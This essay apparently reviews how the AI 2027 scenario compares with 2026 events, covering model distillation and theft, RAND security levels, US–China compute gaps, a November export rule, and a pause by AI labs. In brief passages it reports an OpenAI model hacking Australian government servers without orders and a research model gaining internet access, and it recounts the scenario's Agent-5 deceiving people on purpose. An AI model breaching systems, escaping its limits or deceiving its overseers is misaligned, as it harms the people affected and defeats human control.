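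Distillation gives China only part of what it gains from theft in AI 2027. In that scenario, China steals Agent-2 while OpenBrain is keeping it for internal use, which briefly brings the two countries almost level. A company can distil a model only if it can query it, so it usually has to wait for the release and then spend time training its own. It can follow closely this way but will have trouble catching up. The best models are not completely out of reach, however. In Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, the only misuse case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models was distillation.

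A company that distils also needs chips and data of its own. If the average exchange in the Alibaba campaign contained 1,000 tokens (fragments of words), the whole campaign produced about 29 billion tokens. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion, about 500 times as many, for the initial training of its V3 model. The copied answers therefore can't replace initial training, but they are useful in the later stage, when a model learns to reason through problems and use tools. A reviewer of AI 2027 expected Chinese spies to target the results of this later stage, and distillation supplies some of those results without espionage.

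A stolen model also goes out of date, whereas a company can distil each new release. Distillation is in that respect more like the steady leak of algorithmic secrets in AI 2027 than the single theft of weights. It keeps the American lead from growing but doesn't suddenly remove it. AI 2027 therefore seems right that China would gain a great deal from American research, though the main route known so far is distillation, which is largely unavailable for several months in the scenario.

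The American reaction has also been milder than in the scenario, where the President answers the theft with cyberattacks. The government issued warnings and tightened its rules, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes officials and American AI companies clamping down together in November. If Chinese models now fall further behind, distillation may have mattered a lot, but new limits on chips came in the same month, so it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

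### How well American companies protect their models

Dean forecast that by December 2026 the leading American company would have SL3 security for its weights and SL2 for its secrets. Companies don't publish enough for outsiders to check this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a July 2025 roundtable of about fifty experts, where participants thought many labs still had security closer to that of a university or a start-up than an organisation guarding national secrets.

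They were also concerned that companies are slow to discover breaches and can't see enough of what happens on their own systems. This casts doubt on AI 2027's assumption that OpenBrain would notice the theft at once. Security may have improved since the roundtable, but in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) still expected in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if an American company soon built an AI that could replace human researchers, China would probably be able to steal its training recipe and perhaps its weights.

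RAND now has a separate scale for protecting such recipes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five "insight security levels", ISL1 to ISL5, based on the same five classes of attacker as the scale for weights. A company has to protect its weights first and then add these measures, because a thief can work out some of a model's methods from its weights.

The first two levels require little more than ordinary good practice. At ISL3, a company classifies its documents, watches for disloyal staff, divides its network into separate parts and checks its suppliers. The top two levels might require government-style vetting, shielded rooms from which no signals escape, and limits on whom researchers talk to and where they travel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some of these measures may be impossible without the government's help.

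They identify 44 ways to get at a secret, many of which involve no hacking. The experts they consulted thought that even the weakest class of attacker could plausibly use human sources, so the main principle at the higher levels is to divide up the knowledge so that few people know all of it. For example, if 2,000 employees know an important method and each has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking it, about ten leaks are likely. If only 100 know it, there is a 61 percent chance that nobody leaks it. The drawback is that researchers can't freely discuss their work with colleagues who might improve it.

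The RAND framework makes one of Dean's forecasts look doubtful. In his table, the security of OpenBrain's secrets rises from SL3 to SL5 between August and December 2027. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that might need the top security levels to start planning buildings, staff vetting and supply chains now, even if they won't need those levels for years. A company that began in August would probably not finish by December, unless AI or the government greatly sped up the work.

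### How far behind China is

AI 2027 put its leading Chinese company about six months behind in mid-2026. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. That average is close to the scenario's figure, but Epoch compared released models. The gap between the companies' best internal models could be longer or shorter, depending on how long each company waits before release.

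China's share of the world's compute is harder to measure, partly because smuggling goes unreported. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis found that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million of them. The total computing power would be higher if many of the chips are newer models, which do more work per watt. AI 2027 had smugglers supplying about 450,000 chips in the year to mid-2026, out of a total Chinese stock of 3 million. SemiAnalysis may be counting several years of shipments, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but smuggling has clearly not been much smaller than the scenario assumed.

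The smuggled chips include some of Nvidia's best. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least two data centres linked to Megaspeed had GB200 and GB300 chips, which Washington had not approved for export to China. The United States has since blacklisted Megaspeed.

Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries. A count of chips in China excludes these, so Chinese developers could be using more than 12 percent of the world's compute even if China contains less.

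AI 2027's forecast that China would nationalise AI research has been the least accurate. In the scenario, China's AI companies are working as one by now, but the six that the American agencies accuse are still separate businesses. A secret programme could exist alongside them, but a change as large as the one in the scenario would be difficult to hide. If Beijing cares mainly about putting AI to use, it may also be less interested in such a programme than AI 2027 assumed.

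This failure affects the rest of the story, in which DeepCent keeps up with OpenBrain in 2027 because it has nearly all of China's new chips. If several Chinese companies keep sharing the country's compute, each will have much less than DeepCent does in the story, and stolen weights would help them less.

### The November chip rule

In November 2026 the United States issued a rule aimed at stopping Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses the term "super intelligence" chips, but the rule covers the advanced chips companies use for AI today.

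According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since 19 November if they know that a data centre will provide significant compute to companies based in China or owned by a China-based company. The threshold is 12 million points on an official scale of processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a Chinese customer could still rent roughly 760 H100s. Companies train leading models on tens of thousands of chips or more. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a customer can't get around the limit by spreading its work across them.

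Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The government also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned customers. Nvidia then stopped shipments to all of these countries except Brazil, according to AI Forecast Ledger's news digest. AIAIAI.FYI reports that by 5 December SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule.

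The same rule formally repeals the special export classification for model weights. The Biden administration introduced that classification in January 2025, and the Trump administration said four months later that it would not enforce it. The repeal makes little difference to spies, because they operate outside the licensing system, but it leaves chips as the main subject of American export controls on AI.

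Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips, according to unnamed sources quoted by The Business Times in November. If every Chinese company slowed to half speed while American companies continued as before, a seven-month lead would grow to 13 months within a year.

The real effect could be much smaller. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese companies may train their models inside China, where they have Huawei's chips and the smuggled ones, and use foreign data centres mainly to serve customers. Moonshot's estimate is also about when models are released, which may not match the speed of research. But if the rule works, the AI Futures Project would need to revise its forecast of a closer race in the 2030s, which assumed that enforcement of export controls would not improve.

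### Attacks, threats and a false report about a ship

No public evidence shows that either government has attacked the other's AI projects, and neither has openly threatened to. The United States has applied pressure through licences, blacklists and warnings. This is consistent with AI 2027, in which the cyberattacks come only after a theft in February 2027.

Events are less consistent with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies on threats of sabotage. A threat deters only if the other side knows about it, and Beijing has not publicly named a point at which it would act, even though American companies are automating more of their research every month. The first steps on MAIM's escalation ladder are secret, so China could already have corrupted an American training run that engineers blamed on a software fault. Governments could also be deterring each other in private.

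The closest known call between US and Chinese forces that involved AI arose from a false intelligence report and had nothing to do with an AI project. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the report circulated in the US military, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and officers began planning to intercept the ship. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), in The Intercept, recounts that an analyst at Special Operations Command had used a large language model to produce the report. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes a plan to board the ship.

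All three articles rely on CNN's unnamed sources, so they count as one piece of evidence. Biddle argues that the mistake could have led to human extinction, but that would have required American troops to board the ship, China to respond with force, and both sides to keep escalating until they used nuclear weapons. The United States made a similar mistake without AI in 1993, when it accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The American navy followed the ship for weeks, and inspectors found nothing. China was furious, but the dispute did not lead to fighting.

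The incident is closer to the warning by Rendall and colleagues that a war could start by mistake than to the path to war in most of the scenarios. Nobody was trying to steal or sabotage a model, and neither country feared that the other was about to build superintelligence. The incident also partly resembles Agent-5's false warnings about Chinese weapons in the race ending of AI 2027. In both cases, people trusted what an AI told them about China when checking it properly would have taken time. But Agent-5 deceives people on purpose, whereas nothing in the published accounts suggests that the real model had a plan.

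In the Hoover Institution's game, the AI controls a ship's defences and the players know that it has misfired. In the real case, the error was in the information that officers were using to make decisions. Crisis games could test this kind of error more directly by giving half the groups a false AI-written briefing and recording how many of them ask where it came from.

AI agents have also broken into other organisations' computers without anyone ordering an attack. On the second day of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. The Straits Times' *What if an AI system started a war that no one wanted?* (2026) treats this as the first sign that AI could cause hostile acts without a political decision. Australia, an American ally, did not learn of the June breach until September, according to Information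 Age. If the servers had belonged to a Chinese ministry that noticed the breach at once, Beijing would have had to decide whether Washington was responsible. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency faced the same question from the American side.

### What the two governments have agreed

President Trump gave a state dinner for Xi at the White House on 24 September. The Straits Times column, published six days later, calls the visit an opportunity to agree on guard rails for AI and argues that the world still needs them. The two leaders have announced no limit on AI development or plan to inspect each other's data centres. Even the easier steps in AI 2040, such as sending inspectors to chip factories, remain proposals.

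Neither America nor China joined the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Six countries signed, including France and Canada, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta. According to The Next Web, the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Such an agreement would hardly slow a race even if America and China signed it. Still, a government that won't accept such mild terms is unlikely to accept foreign inspectors soon, though it might prefer to make a deal directly with its main rival.

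AI 2027 did not predict an agreement by December 2026, so the lack of one is not evidence against it. In its race ending, China does not offer a treaty until November 2027. The November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, an official journal, expressed fear of losing control of AI, but Beijing has not made an offer comparable to that treaty.

OpenAI has been more willing to pause than the teams in Intelligence Rising, which never delayed a finished system for safety. It announced a two-week pause of some of its training in August, according to Axios. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

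Players who waited expected to lose the game, while OpenAI gave up only 11 days, or about 5 percent of a seven-month lead over China. Its American competitors are closer behind and could have gained more from the delay. OpenAI also had a specific problem that it knew how to fix, the model's access to the internet, whereas the committee in AI 2027 has neither clear evidence of a problem nor a known solution. OpenAI's pauses show that a leading company can stop briefly under competition, but not what it would do if it might lose its lead by stopping.

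### Forecasts for 2027 and the time left for a deal

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later after it published AI 2027, then moved earlier again. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 and Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further change in August.

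In November the group made a much larger change to its forecast. Lifland and colleagues now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as an AI that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50 percent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

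Their main evidence is a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of AI 2027. This figure concerns how much AI speeds up AI research, which drives an intelligence explosion. It is compatible with the finding in July that progress was at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, because that finding combined measurements such as test scores and company revenues. At the end of 2025, the speed-up was one of the measures that had fallen behind the scenario.

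The new estimate is uncertain and covers only one company. METR would not be surprised if the true rate of progress were as low as 1.3 times the historical rate or as high as three times. In August, even the most aggressive version of METR's own model put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4 percent, so either the model or the new estimate is badly wrong. METR published quickly and warned of possible errors, though it thinks they are unlikely to change the main conclusions.

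It also projected the trend in several ways. Extending recent gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The group's full model, limited to runs that fit METR's estimate for November, gives February 2027. These results agree fairly well, but some of the methods rely on the same METR estimate, so an error in it would affect all of them.

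If the forecast is right, AI 2040's deal in 2029 would come too late. Trump and Xi would have to reach a deal before the superhuman researcher arrives, probably within a year. If the verification technology takes one or two years to prepare, as Alexander expected, work that began in December 2026 would finish between December 2027 and December 2028. By then, AI could already be doing most of the research. An earlier agreement would have to rely on simpler checks, such as visits to large data centres and chip factories.

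Lifland and colleagues therefore want the whole industry to pause first and governments to make an international agreement afterwards. If China didn't join the pause, the American lead would limit how long it could last. Suppose the lead is seven months, American companies have recently worked at 1.5 times the ordinary pace, and Chinese companies continue at the ordinary pace. By the same calculation as for OpenBrain, American companies could pause for 7 × 1.5 = 10.5 months before China caught up, which is slightly less than the shortest estimate of the time the verification technology would need. If the chip rule cut Chinese companies to half speed, the pause could last 21 months, which is most of the time the technology might need.

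A pause would also leave Chinese companies with no new American models to distil, which could slow them further. But the theft of model weights could end the American lead at any point during the pause, and American companies would have to protect their most valuable models with the security they have now. China would also have to be willing to negotiate with a government that had just cut off its supply of chips.
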